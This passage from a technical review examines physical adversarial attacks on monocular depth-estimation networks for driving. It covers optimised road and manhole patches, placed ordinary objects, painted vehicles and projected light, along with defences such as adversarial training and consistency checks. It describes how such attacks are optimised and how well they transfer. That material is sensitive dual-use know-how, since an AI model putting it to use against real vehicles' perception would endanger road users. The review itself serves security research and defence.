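| DPT | 5.34 | 3.09 | 58% |

On seven of the eight networks, the patches kept more than half of their effect when tested on other types of obstacle. The exception was GLPN, where a patch made with pedestrians had a ratio of 1.188 on pedestrians but only 0.057 on cars and −0.011 on roadblocks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the patches can affect whatever appears in front of them, but that conclusion is too strong for GLPN.

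The results still suggest that most patches did not depend on the details of one kind of obstacle. This could be because a patch changes how the network interprets the ground beneath an obstacle. But the obstacles in these tests all touched the ground at about the same height in the image, so a patch could simply affect the prediction for whatever occupies a particular part of the image. Testing the same patch with obstacles at different distances or in the next lane would help distinguish these explanations.

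### Transfer to other networks

Patches hardly transferred between networks. Liu and colleagues made patches for networks such as DPT and tested them on others. The average shift ratios were 0.009 for pedestrians, −0.023 for cars and −0.067 for roadblocks. Three established techniques for improving transfer, including optimising a patch against several networks at once, gave ratios from −0.064 to 0.011.

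Liu and colleagues report no shift ratio for an ordinary road marking, so their main results alone do not separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of placing any large marking under the obstacle. The test with patches made for another network partly makes up for this missing control. Those patches are also large, unusual markings in the same place, and on average they changed the output by less than 7%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the optimised pattern, although increases in some scenes could have cancelled out decreases in others.

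The near-zero ratios suggest that each patch relied on responses peculiar to its own network. A patch that imitated a depth cue all the networks had learned, such as the convergence of lane edges, should have had some effect on the others. The networks may all be sensitive to the road near an obstacle without relying on the same cue there.

Patches attached to obstacles also transfer poorly between networks. Jiang and colleagues tested their switchable obstacle patches on Monodepth2, ManyDepth, MiDaS and Depth Anything. An attack counted as successful only if the patch caused the intended errors when triggered and left the prediction nearly unchanged otherwise. Success rates were between 56% and 85% on the network a patch was made for, but no higher than 18.5% on any other. The highest transfer rates involved Monodepth2 and ManyDepth, two convolutional networks with similar designs.

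Patches also transfer poorly between networks that estimate depth from two cameras. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) optimised patches separately against each of the four stages of stereo matching. They tested the patches on nine stereo networks, which gave 72 combinations of a source network and a different target. The most transferable kind of patch transferred poorly in 85% of combinations, and two of the other three kinds did so in every combination.

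In the same study, patches found by searching over whole visual patterns instead of adjusting individual pixels transferred better. The near-zero results for AdvRM therefore apply to one way of making patches and do not rule out a road pattern that works on many monocular networks. However, stereo networks match two views, so a pattern that confuses the matching may have no effect on a network that sees only one image.

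### The scale-model trial

Liu and colleagues tested a printed patch on a miniature road at a scale of about 1:50, with a model car as the obstacle and Monodepth2 as the network. The camera positions covered the equivalent of 3 m. The patch made the car look farther away in every frame. The average shift ratio was 1.088, compared with 1.868 for cars in the simulation.

The small scale need not affect the geometry if the camera's height is scaled down too. To match KITTI's camera height of 1.65 m at this scale, the camera would have to be only 3.3 cm above the printed road. Liu and colleagues do not state the height or focal length they used, so it is unclear how closely their images matched Monodepth2's training images. The model car, at about 1:56, was also slightly small for the lane.

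A miniature cannot reproduce the appearance of a real road. Asphalt reflects light differently from printed paper, and a patch seen at a shallow angle from a moving vehicle may blur or lose contrast. The miniature trial shows that the pattern survived printing and photography over a small range of viewpoints, but not how well the patch would work on a street. It also included no ordinary marking for comparison. The full-size road trial by Cheng and colleagues is much stronger evidence of a physical effect.

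### A patch that changes the depth of the road itself

Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, also placed patches on the road, but to make the road surface itself look like a nearby obstacle, so that a vehicle stops or steers around it. The patches resemble manhole covers. The depth objective covers only the patch area, as in the early work of Yamanaka and colleagues, and pushes the predicted distance there towards zero. Some versions also attack a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as road, building and so on.

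The tests used 2,656 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, split into training, validation and test sets. Suryanto and colleagues measured the relative change in predicted distance on the patch. They also counted the road pixels whose predicted distance changed by more than 25% and divided that count by the number of pixels in the patch. The table shows the results for Monodepth2.

| Pattern on the road | Average change on the patch | Affected road area, relative to the patch |
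|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manhole cover | 3% | 0.02 |
| Artistic manhole cover | 4% | 0.04 |
| Random pattern | 3% | 0.01 |
| Earlier method of Yamanaka and colleagues | 35% | 1.62 |
| Optimised cover, depth only | 43% | 2.39 |
| Optimised cover, depth and segmentation | 43% | 2.34 |

The first three rows provide the kind of control that AdvRM lacks. An unfamiliar object on the road had almost no effect on Monodepth2, but an optimised object of the same kind had a large effect. These controls measure the depth of the road, so they do not show whether an ordinary marking would change the predicted distance of a car beyond it.

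The optimised covers affected more than twice their own area, although the objective included only the patch. Suryanto and colleagues observed that the affected region extended from the patch towards the camera, to the bottom of the image. In AdvRM, the effect had to extend upwards to the obstacle. The manhole study's affected-area measure counts only road pixels, so it gives no evidence about obstacles. The study also did not compare the road with other surfaces, so it neither confirms nor contradicts road dependence.

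The effect was also limited to short range. The average change fell steadily from 48% to 25% as the patch moved away from the camera. In a simulated approach, the cover began to affect Monodepth2 only when it was 2.4 m away, and the change peaked at 45%. At 2.4 m, a 45% change is about one metre.

New covers that Suryanto and colleagues optimised for Depth Hints and ManyDepth changed the predicted distance by 33% and 28%, respectively. Because each network had its own pattern, these results show that the method works on several networks, but not that one patch transfers between them.

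When they optimised a cover at a single position and tested it at varied positions, the change fell from 42% to 19%. AdvRM's simulations keep the patch and the obstacle at about the same place in the image, so its shift ratios may overstate the patch's effect as a vehicle approaches it. The miniature trial covers only a small part of that approach.

### Later tests of road patches

Later papers have more often repeated than tested the claim that depth models rely heavily on road regions. In 2026, He and colleagues described AdvRM as exploiting this reliance, but their own experiments concerned scratched lenses. Jiang and colleagues adopted AdvRM's 14% threshold and included four of its eight networks, but placed their patches on obstacles in the depth experiments. Other researchers have put posters on the road to deceive 3D object detectors, which perform a different task from depth estimation.

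*AdvFMEA* (Anand Pandya, Siddalingaswamy and Singh, 2025) comes closer to a follow-up. It adapts a safety-engineering method that rates each possible failure by its risk, and includes manipulated road markings among the threats. Across seven models, in CARLA and on KITTI, the study found that transformers were systematically vulnerable to false depths, while small convolutional networks had higher rates of safety-critical errors. This suggests that newer architectures have not removed the problem. The study compares architectures rather than patch locations, so it doesn't show whether patches affect depth estimates differently on the road than elsewhere.

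Researchers do not appear to have repeated AdvRM's location comparison on any other network. These studies also do not report a road-patch attack on Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro or UniDepth. Metric models such as Depth Pro and UniDepth would be especially useful to test because they output depth in metres, so the change in an obstacle's estimated distance could be measured directly, without a shift ratio.

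## Whole objects, painted vehicles and projected light

Solid objects, paint and light can also change predicted depth, and researchers have tested them beside the road, on the road and on obstacles. Some studies optimise a pattern pixel by pixel, as patch attacks do. Others use ordinary objects or pictures, which makes it easier to investigate which depth cue caused the error.

### Ordinary objects near a target

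In the π-Jack attack, Zheng and colleagues optimised only the choice of object, its position and its orientation, without altering its appearance. They used nine types of everyday object, including ladders, barrier poles, flags, rubbish bins and clumps of grass, and placed them on pavements, lawns, car parks and parts of the road shoulder. They aimed to change the predicted distances to trees, buildings, bushes, vehicles and traffic signs.

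The attacker sees only the network's depth maps, but knows the camera's focal length and mounting position, which determine where an object would appear in the image and how large. The search has three stages:

1. Find the parts of the image that affect the target's predicted depth, by deleting one part at a time.
2. Within that area, keep only the places where an object could stand without floating in the air or obstructing traffic.
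3. Draw the object into the photograph with matching light and shadow, and look for the position and orientation that change the target's depth most.

The last stage uses particle swarm optimisation. A group of candidate placements searches the possible positions and angles, and each candidate shifts towards both its own best placement so far and the group's best. The score is the sum of |D − D′| over the target's pixels, where D and D′ are the predicted depths without and with the object. Because of the absolute value, a change in either direction raises the score, and Zheng and colleagues could not tell in advance whether a target would appear nearer or farther away.

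In 500 KITTI scenes with objects drawn in, Monodepth2's average depth error was 14.75 m. The median error was highest for trees (19.7 m) and lowest for vehicles (11.2 m) and traffic signs (10.2 m). The paper does not give the targets' distances, which are important because an error of 11 m matters far more for a car at 12 m than for one at 60 m.

The π-Jack scenes designed for Monodepth2 also caused depth errors in two other networks, though the average error was about 2 m lower on Depth Hints and 3 m lower on ManyDepth. AdvRM's road patches had almost no effect on networks they were not made for. Whole objects may exploit a response that several networks share, while an optimised pattern exploits features specific to one network. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the three networks in the π-Jack tests have similar designs and AdvRM's transfer tests included transformers.

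The error depended on where the object stood. The median error stayed around 20 m when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but could be as low as 3 m when the object was 40 m away. Zheng and colleagues also compared six surfaces: roads, pavements, lawns, car parks, pedestrian crossings and squares. Objects on roads caused the largest errors, which the researchers attribute to roads being the most salient regions in the camera's view.

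This agrees with AdvRM's comparison of locations and has a similar weakness. The paper does not report whether the objects' distances from the camera and from the target were the same on every surface, so errors on the road may have been larger only because the objects there were closer. Errors were smaller on pedestrian crossings, which are also part of the road surface, and this suggests that the surface alone does not explain the ranking.

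### What the objects changed

After inspecting their results, Zheng and colleagues described two mechanisms. An object can make a target seem closer to it by sharing the target's texture or continuing the lines of the scene. It can also make the target blend into something more distant by hiding an important boundary of the target or interrupting the scene's lines.

Their own examples fit other cues at least as well. In one real scene, a traffic sign hid the base of a tree, and the tree then appeared farther away and merged with another tree behind it. Hiding the base removes the tree's ground contact point, the cue that van Dijk and de Croon found most important in older networks. This effect does not require any change in converging lines.

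The ranking of objects also has two possible explanations. The researchers rated each type by how far its shape could extend its influence beyond its immediate surroundings. Median errors averaged 17.0 m for the four top-rated types and 8.8 m for the other five. A long object adds a strong line to the scene, which could disturb perspective, but it is also more likely to cross the target's outline. The network might then treat the two as one object.

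Overlap also creates a measurement problem. The error is averaged over the target's original region, and the paper does not mention excluding the pixels that the new object hides. Suppose a pole 10 m away covers a fifth of a tree 40 m away. The true depth of those pixels falls by 30 m, so the average would change by 6 m even if the network made no mistake. Occlusion cannot explain every case, because in one example a clump of grass changed the predicted depth of a bush that it did not touch in the image.

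Zheng and colleagues do not report two useful controls, one that places the same objects at random in the permitted area and one that replaces each object with a plain grey shape of the same outline. Their results show that an ordinary object can change the estimated distance of something else, but not that perspective is the reason.

### Tests on closed roads and in a driving simulator

The researchers also photographed real objects in 200 scenes at test sites and on closed roads. The average error was 10.14 m, about two thirds of the error for the composited images, and the ranking of objects and targets was similar. The effect therefore probably didn't come only from unnatural-looking edits.

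Some robustness tests used the factory-fitted front camera of an Audi Q7, but the depth networks were research models rather than the car's own software. None of the tests used a real self-driving vehicle.

The attack was tested with objects placed in AWSIM, a driving simulator connected to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without other traffic, the simulated car made improper lane changes in 63.4% of cases, braked abruptly in 55.0%, and left its course and hit something in 23.9%. With traffic, it hit vehicles or pedestrians in 42.4%. All these rates were zero without the attack.

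The simulation used a scene with no added object as its baseline, so part of the effect could be an ordinary reaction to a ladder or bin at the roadside. Autoware also used BEVDet, a multi-camera 3D object detector, rather than one of the three depth networks. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that added objects can disrupt a camera-based driving system than that errors in single-image depth caused the collisions.

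Zheng and colleagues also tested MonoCon, which detects vehicles in three dimensions from one image. Its average precision at the most lenient threshold fell from 91.0% to 20.3%. Roadblocks were among the three objects that harmed detection most, although they had caused the smallest depth errors of the nine types, so the damage to detection did not simply follow the size of the depth error.

### Generated objects in sensitive regions

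*Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) combines the two approaches by optimising the appearance of an object that still looks normal. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, to fill part of a driving photograph with an object that suits the place, such as a traffic cone. At each step, gradients from the depth network steer the result towards doubling the target's predicted depth.

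Both the attack and its region selection are white-box. The method divides the image into patches and trims any overlap with the target. In each patch, it optimises a disturbance to change the target's predicted depth as much as possible, then ranks the patches by the change achieved. Like π-Jack's deletion test, this measures the response to a sizeable change. Excluding the target's pixels also avoids the occlusion problem in π-Jack.

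The tests used 459 KITTI scenes with their original traffic, including parked cars and pedestrians beside the road. The table gives the mean relative shift ratio, also used in the AdvRM study, for one road patch and for different numbers of generated objects.

| Network | AdvRM road patch | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Depth Hints | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
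| ManyDepth | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| MonoDEVSNet | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Depth Anything | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms AdvRM, but with a single object it does so only on ManyDepth and Depth Anything. They also do not match the total area of the generated objects to that of the road patch, so four objects may have covered more pixels than the patch.

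The low figures for AdvRM are more surprising, because Liu and colleagues' own averages were about 8 times as high on Monodepth2 and 12 times as high on Depth Anything. Their obstacles all touched the patch, whereas many real traffic objects in the new scenes would have been some distance from it. The drop is consistent with the suggestion that much of a road patch's effect comes from being next to the obstacle. But Chen and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of AdvRM, since they note that Liu and colleagues released few experimental details.

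They also separated the effect of location from that of the steering, using Monodepth2.

| Version | One object | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered objects in selected regions | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Steered objects in random regions | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary generated objects | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The selected regions were four to five times as effective as random ones. Random regions could be anywhere in the image, including far from the target, so this comparison does not separate the effect of closeness from that of the kind of surface. The paper also does not report how many of the selected regions were on the road. Each further region added nearly as much to the effect as the one before, so sensitivity was not confined to one spot.

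Ordinary generated objects had almost no average effect, which seems to contradict π-Jack's results. Part of the gap comes from how the effects were measured. The shift ratio keeps the sign of each change, so targets that move closer cancel out targets that move away, while π-Jack counts every change as positive. π-Jack also searches for the most harmful placement of an ordinary object, and its targets included trees and buildings, where errors in metres can be large. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same targets with both measures.

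In the physical tests, Chen and colleagues printed a picture of one generated object for each of three targets and used only Monodepth2. The shift ratio was 0.42 for a pedestrian (0.55 in the edited images), 0.18 for a cyclist (0.21) and 0.11 for a vehicle (0.14). They did not compare the printed pictures with a real cone or manhole cover in the same place. The transformer in the study was the first version of Depth Anything, so the attack remains untested on the newest depth models.

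### Patterns covering a whole vehicle

A flat patch on a car's rear is hard to see from the side. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024; not the π-Jack team) addresses this by covering the entire vehicle. Its method, 3D²Fool, optimises a small square pattern and repeats it across the bodywork. The optimisation applies random flips, rotations and crops so that the pattern doesn't depend on the shape of one car, and simulates shadow, glare, rain and fog so that it also works in bad weather. The depth objective is essentially the one Cheng and colleagues used for their patches.

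The tests took place in the CARLA simulator, with the camera 3 to 15 m from the vehicle and at any angle. The table shows the mean depth error in metres for different coverings.

| Network | Normal paint | Random colours | *APARATE* pattern | 3D²Fool | Share of vehicle with an error above 10 m (3D²Fool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 | 3.07 | 6.88 | 12.75 | 50% |
| Depth Hints | 1.12 | 2.83 | 6.05 | 10.31 | 41% |
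| ManyDepth | 0.82 | 1.09 | 3.13 | 6.78 | 25% |
| RobustDepth | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 2.24 | 3% |

The random colours are a useful control. On Monodepth2, they caused about a quarter as much error as the optimised pattern, so unusual paint alone explains some of the error but not most of it. The comparison with *APARATE* is less fair, because its pattern was designed as a flat patch and here had to cover a curved body. RobustDepth, a network trained on simulated bad weather, was much less affected.

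Zheng, Lin and colleagues report how the error on Monodepth2 varied with viewpoint and weather:

- **Angle:** the error exceeded 20 m between 60° and 120° and between 230° and 300°. If 0° is the front or rear, these are views of the side. The pattern worked less well where little of it was visible or the surface sloped steeply.
- **Distance:** most of the attacks they compared worked well up to about 9 m and weakened beyond that.
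- **Weather:** compared with cloudy conditions, the error fell by 3.9% in sunshine and 3.4% in rain. It rose in fog, where Monodepth2 was already less accurate without an attack.

The averages over all angles may therefore overstate the danger to a following car, which mostly sees the rear. The same pattern worked on other objects, with errors of 14.1 m for trucks, 15.1 m for buses and 8.4 m for pedestrians.

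For the physical test, the team covered a 1:24 model Tesla with the printed pattern and took 300 photographs. The error on Monodepth2 was 10.2 m outdoors and 10.7 m indoors, compared with 1.1 m and 1.2 m for the uncovered car. The model car is only about 20 cm long, so these figures describe the network's output, not distances in the scene. The team did not test a model car with random colours.

As with Cheng and colleagues' patches, the large errors in the simulator occurred even though the road, the car's shadow and the point where the car met the ground stayed the same.

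Two later papers extend work on three-dimensional attacks. In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) attack object detection and depth estimation together and aim to control the direction of the depth error. In *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a black-box attack for driving scenes.

### Projected light

A projector can change how an object looks without anyone touching the object. It can only add light, and the object's own colour still shows through, so the attacker has less control than with a printed patch.

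In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) project a pattern onto a real object, photograph it, run the depth network on the photograph and use the result to propose better patterns. The attack is black-box because it needs only the network's depth map. Using a 1:12 model of a room, they tried to make a piece of furniture disappear by matching the depth map of the room without it.

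They measure success with a presence rate. For each pixel, they divide the remaining difference from the background's depth by the original difference, then average the results. The rate is 1 if the object is fully present and 0 if it has vanished. On the small version of Depth Anything V2, the rate for a model locker fell to 0.312, so on average about 69% of the difference had gone. Except at the locker's edges, the predicted depth wrongly reached the wall behind it.

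This is one of the few physical attacks on a newer depth model, but the result for that model comes from one object in one miniature scene. The search also took tens of thousands of trial projections onto a stationary object, which would not be possible with a moving car. Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are clearly visible. They do not compare the patterns with plain bright light, which might on its own weaken the shading and edges that reveal an object's shape.

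The other tests used a network from 2016. A pattern optimised in a computer simulation made half of the locker vanish in the simulation, but caused less severe errors when projected onto the real model. Daimo and Ono's earlier projection attack (2023) had the same problem. These failures are a reason to be careful with physical claims that rest on simulation alone.

### Flat pictures, mirrors and painted illusions

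Pictures can mislead depth networks without being optimised to do so. *Playing for Depth* (2018) listed mirrors and wall posters among the scenes that cause errors, because a network may estimate the depth of the reflected or printed scene instead of the surface. Later datasets measure how much such scenes still mislead networks. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced MonoTrap, which has 26 scenes with flat patterns that resemble holes in walls or floors, or transparent surfaces with objects behind them. The paper shows examples of these patterns fooling monocular methods.

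*3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* reports results for newer models on 617 real images of printed pictures, screens and painted surfaces. The table shows the mean relative error before and after fitting the predictions to the true depths with one scale and one offset.

| Model | Before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Metric3D | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Depth Anything V2, metric version | 0.52 | 0.17 |

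Fitting removed at least half of each model's error, which suggests that much of the error may have been a general error of scale rather than a response to the illusion. The remaining errors were larger than those of most networks that match two camera views, such as RAFT-Stereo, whose error was 0.04. Two views reveal that a printed picture is flat because its points shift between the views as points on a plane do.

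Glass and mirrors pose a different problem from flat pictures. On a separate dataset, Depth Anything V2's disparity error rose from 2.9 pixels on other surfaces to 7.2 pixels on transparent ones. The error of RAFT-Stereo, which uses two cameras, rose from 3.1 to 9.6 pixels. A second camera therefore helps less with glass than with flat pictures.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art and murals that appear three-dimensional. About 80% of the scenes are outdoors and 40% are on pedestrian walkways. The photographs have no measured depths, so the researchers test whether the predicted surface is smooth. For three neighbouring depths a, b and c, the second difference a − 2b + c is zero if the depth changes at a constant rate and grows where the surface bends. Large values inside a painting on a flat wall suggest that the model has predicted structure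 that isn't there.

All the tested models predicted such structure, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro, Marigold and ZoeDepth. In a control, editing the illusion out of an image while keeping the surroundings reduced the score from 861 to about 54, which is good evidence that the painting itself caused most of the effect.

The scores are less suitable for ranking models. Nguyen and colleagues first rescale the depths inside each painting to a common range, so a shallow ripple and a deep hole can receive the same score. The scores also depend on the type of output. Inverse depth changes at a constant rate down the image of a flat road, by the ground contact relation, but depth in metres does not. A metric model could therefore score above zero for a perfectly flat prediction.

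The study also tests how the surroundings affect predictions by cropping them out. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road from the full photograph but imaginary obstacles when given only the painted section. Across the dataset, cropping changed the predicted structure in all the models, but the published measure uses absolute values, so it does not show whether the predictions got worse. Cropping also moves the horizon row within the image and removes nearby objects, so the test does not isolate which missing information mattered.

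## Defences, and what they show about the learned cues

The simplest defences filter the image before it reaches the depth network. Cheng and colleagues tested five filters against their 2022 obstacle patch: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, median blur, added random noise, and autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. They measured the error with and without the patch, because a useful filter must keep both low.

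With four of the filters, the patch still caused an error of more than 5 m. Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, weakened the attack but also made normal predictions much worse. A blur wide enough to erase a patch also erases real details of the same size, which may include the dark edge beneath a distant car.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such filters mainly suit digital attacks. Compression can remove the small changes that make up faint noise, but they had already optimised their patch to withstand changes in size, rotation and brightness.

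Guesmi and colleagues tried compression, noise and median blur against *APARATE*, and again median blur harmed normal predictions. With the filters, the average error was 0.2 in scaled disparity. They equate this with more than 5 m, but that conversion has the same flaw as their headline figure. Without a filter, the error for close obstacles was 0.55, so the filters may have removed more than half of the effect if the two averages cover similar scenes.

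Neither study reports whether the researchers optimised the patch again with the filter in place, as an attacker who knew about the filter could do. This matters little for the four filters that failed, but median blur's partial success might not hold against such an attacker. Hu and Okatani's masking defence, for example, lost most of its benefit against noise designed to defeat it.

### Adversarial training without depth labels

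Adversarial training attacks a network repeatedly during training and adjusts it to give the right answer despite the attack. Networks such as Monodepth2 learn from pairs of views instead of measured distances, so no right answer is available. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, use the geometry of the two views instead:

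1. Treat a photograph of an object as a flat board of the object's true size, and paste it into two neighbouring views of a KITTI scene, as each camera would see it.
2. Alter some of the object's pixels in one view so that the network overestimates its distance.
3. Run the depth network on the altered view.
4. Use the predicted depths to rebuild the unaltered version of that view from the other view, and adjust the network to reduce the mismatch.

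KITTI's paired cameras are 0.54 m apart, so a car at 7 m shifts by about 56 pixels between full-size images. If the altered pixels make the network predict 14 m, the rebuilding step uses a shift of 28 pixels and copies the wrong part of the image. The mismatch between the rebuilt and real images gives the network a training error without requiring the car's true distance.

The training attack can change up to a tenth of the object's pixels, each by any amount, so it resembles a sticker more closely than faint noise does. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks against faint noise covering the whole object.

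On normal KITTI images, the mean absolute error rose slightly, from 2.125 m to 2.160 m for Monodepth2 and from 2.021 m to 2.123 m for Depth Hints. The next table shows how many metres the attacks moved the predicted depth before and after adversarial training. The researchers computed a separate white-box attack for each network.

| Attack on the object | Monodepth2, before | Monodepth2, after | Depth Hints, before | Depth Hints, after |
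|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 0.27 |
| One third of pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 6.03 | 0.48 |
| Faint noise | 11.68 | 1.53 | 6.44 | 1.27 |
| Stronger noise | 17.10 | 3.46 | 18.37 | 3.09 |
| Patch by the method of Mathew and colleagues | 2.71 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The reductions are large, including for kinds of attack absent from the training. The patch result for Depth Hints is less informative because that patch had little effect to begin with.

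Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, extended the work and compared the two-view method with training on depth labels. With one tenth of the pixels altered, Monodepth2 trained on labels from a laser scanner had an error of 0.75 m, three times its error with the two-view method. A lack of labels therefore did not limit robustness.

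### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Altered pixels computed for the label-trained version of Monodepth2 caused an error of 0.29 m on the version trained with two views, slightly more than the 0.25 m from a direct white-box attack on that version. A white-box attacker could have reused the same pixels, so the difference suggests that the direct attack had not found the worst pattern.

A second noise attack, meant to be more reliable than the standard one, moved the hardened Monodepth2's predictions by 0.93 m, compared with 1.53 m for the standard attack at the same noise limit. The errors in the table are therefore better read as a lower bound on the error a determined attacker could cause.

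The physical test used the printed patch from 2022 on a real car. Cheng and colleagues show that the hole it made in the depth map disappears with the hardened network, but they give no average error. Both networks' depth maps come from the same filmed scenes, so the patch was probably not re-optimised for the hardened network.

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues attacked the hardened network with their own patches. The patches were less effective than on the original network but still worked, and the hardened network also made considerable errors on normal images. This conflicts with the small increase in error that Cheng and colleagues report. Both findings could be right, because an average over whole KITTI images gives little weight to cars.

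### New objects and locations

The reduction from 6.08 m to 0.25 m was measured on the same photograph of a black SUV that the researchers used in training. They also attacked four objects that the network had not seen during adversarial training, again altering a tenth of the pixels.

| Object | Error before | Error after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV, used in training | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 4% |
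| Blue saloon | 4.26 m | 0.65 m | 15% |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 m | 1.57 m | 25% |
| White saloon | 4.26 m | 1.41 m | 33% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 m | 1.62 m | 36% |

The defence protected every new object, though less well than it protected the training car. Protection was weakest for the barrier, the object least like a car. Training on more photographs might narrow the gap.

The evidence on location is weaker. Cheng and colleagues attacked a square at the centre of indoor scenes. Altering a tenth of the pixels caused an error of 3.87 m on the original Monodepth2 and 0.16 m on the hardened one, so protection did not require a car or a road. However, the equations for pasting objects during training put each object's centre on the camera's viewing axis, close to the middle of a KITTI image, so the square was in roughly the same part of the image as the training objects.

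Taken literally, the same equations also put objects at the wrong height. The lower edge of a car 1.5 m tall would be 0.75 m below the viewing axis, although the road is 1.65 m below KITTI's cameras. Judged by where it meets the ground, a car 7 m away would therefore appear to be about 15 m away, 2.2 times too far. Because the two views still indicate 7 m, training would reduce the weight the network gives to ground contact for these objects. However, the code may not position objects exactly as the equations do, and 100 people who rated the images gave the objects' locations an average of 7.2 out of 10.

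Another experiment removed the pasted objects and let the training attack alter pixels anywhere in the scene. When the researchers attacked a car after this training, the error was 0.82 m, compared with 0.25 m after the usual training and 6.08 m without either. Most of the protection therefore did not depend on training with attacks on a pasted car. The paper doesn't say which parts of the scene the training attack altered, so the share of those changes that fell on the road is unknown.

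### Whole objects are harder to defend against

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial training against π-Jack, which places ordinary objects near a target. They trained on 100 effective placements. The table gives the remaining depth errors in metres.

| Network | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Training adapted from Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 14.75 | 13.87 | 12.33 |
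| Depth Hints | 12.82 | 10.93 | 9.91 |
| ManyDepth | 11.30 | 9.61 | 8.72 |

Even the better method removed only 16% to 23% of the error. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 100 placements cannot cover all the vulnerable ones. They also point out that π-Jack changes only a few properties, such as an object's position and angle, which gives the network less variety to learn from than a patch in which every pixel can change.

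Another possible reason π-Jack is harder to remove is that it exploits cues the network uses in ordinary scenes. Monodepth2's normal error rose only slightly after training against altered pixels, which suggests that its normal accuracy did not depend on the responses those pixels exploited. A real object can hide a tree's ground contact point or join its outline, and a network that learned to ignore such changes would lose useful depth information. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

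The adapted method might also teach a network to overlook a real object, such as a ladder. Cheng and colleagues paste the same object into both views and alter its surface in one, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe inserting the object into only the later of two frames. If the image to be rebuilt lacks the object, the mismatch is smallest when the network predicts the depth of whatever is behind it. The published comparison covers only attacked scenes, so it would not show this effect.

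### Detection, consistency checks and other sensors

Zheng and colleagues also propose a classifier to reject suspicious images before depth estimation, but do not test one. π-Jack would be hard for such a classifier to detect because it uses ordinary ladders and bins. Patches made to resemble dirt or road markings would also be hard to detect, and an attacker with access to the classifier could optimise a patch to pass it.

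Defences that check the output do not depend on the patch looking unusual. *DepthVanish* (2025), which attacks depth estimation from two cameras, suggests flagging sudden or physically implausible changes in the depth map as a possible defence, but reports no test of it. The geometry still shows what such a check could catch.

Suppose a car drives 2 m towards a stationary obstacle 12 m away. If a patch multiplies every predicted distance by 2.5, the prediction falls by 5 m, from 30 m to 25 m, although the car has travelled only 2 m. A check that compares the change in predicted distance with the car's motion could detect this. If the patch instead adds a constant 18 m, the prediction falls from 30 m to 28 m, which matches the car's motion and passes the check. A moving obstacle is harder to check, because its own motion could explain the extra 3 m in the first case.

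A single depth map can also be internally inconsistent. By the size relation, a car 90 pixels tall in a full-size KITTI image would have to be 3.7 m tall to be 30 m away. The depth of the road at the car's base is a second check. The attack by Liu and colleagues is designed to keep the road's depth unchanged, so a successful patch could leave the road at 12 m while the car standing on it appears at 30 m. An attacker could also make the road look farther away, but this would leave a visible dent in the depth map.

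These checks need reliable outlines, and the first also needs a reasonable estimate of the object's height. They would also have to tolerate ordinary errors caused by slopes, camera tilt and hidden ground contact points. Their false-alarm rates on normal traffic would matter as much as the number of attacks they caught.

A laser scanner or radar measures distance directly, so a printed pattern that misleads a depth network need not affect it. Both *DepthVanish* and Zheng and colleagues suggest combining sensors, again without testing the idea against their attacks. Zheng and colleagues note that this requires calibration, alignment and more computing, and that some carmakers rely on cameras alone. Attackers could also adapt to combined sensors. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier attacks that deceive laser scanners or systems that combine several sensors.

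### From obstacle patches to road patches

Testing whether adversarial training on obstacles also protects against patches on the road could help explain why road patches work. The 2023 and 2024 experiments by Cheng and colleagues do not settle this, because their driving tests attacked the object itself and their indoor tests attacked the centre of the scene. They used Monodepth2, Depth Hints and ManyDepth, so the results provide little evidence about newer models such as Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and UniDepth.

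A direct test would be to optimise road patches separately for the original and the hardened Monodepth2, then compare their effects on the same obstacles. Patches made for the original network would be too easy a test of the hardened one, because road patches hardly transfer between networks even without a defence.

If the hardened network also resisted the new road patches, both kinds of patch would probably exploit some of the same responses to optimised patterns. That resistance, together with nearly unchanged accuracy on normal images, would weaken the case that road patches work by corrupting road information the network needs.

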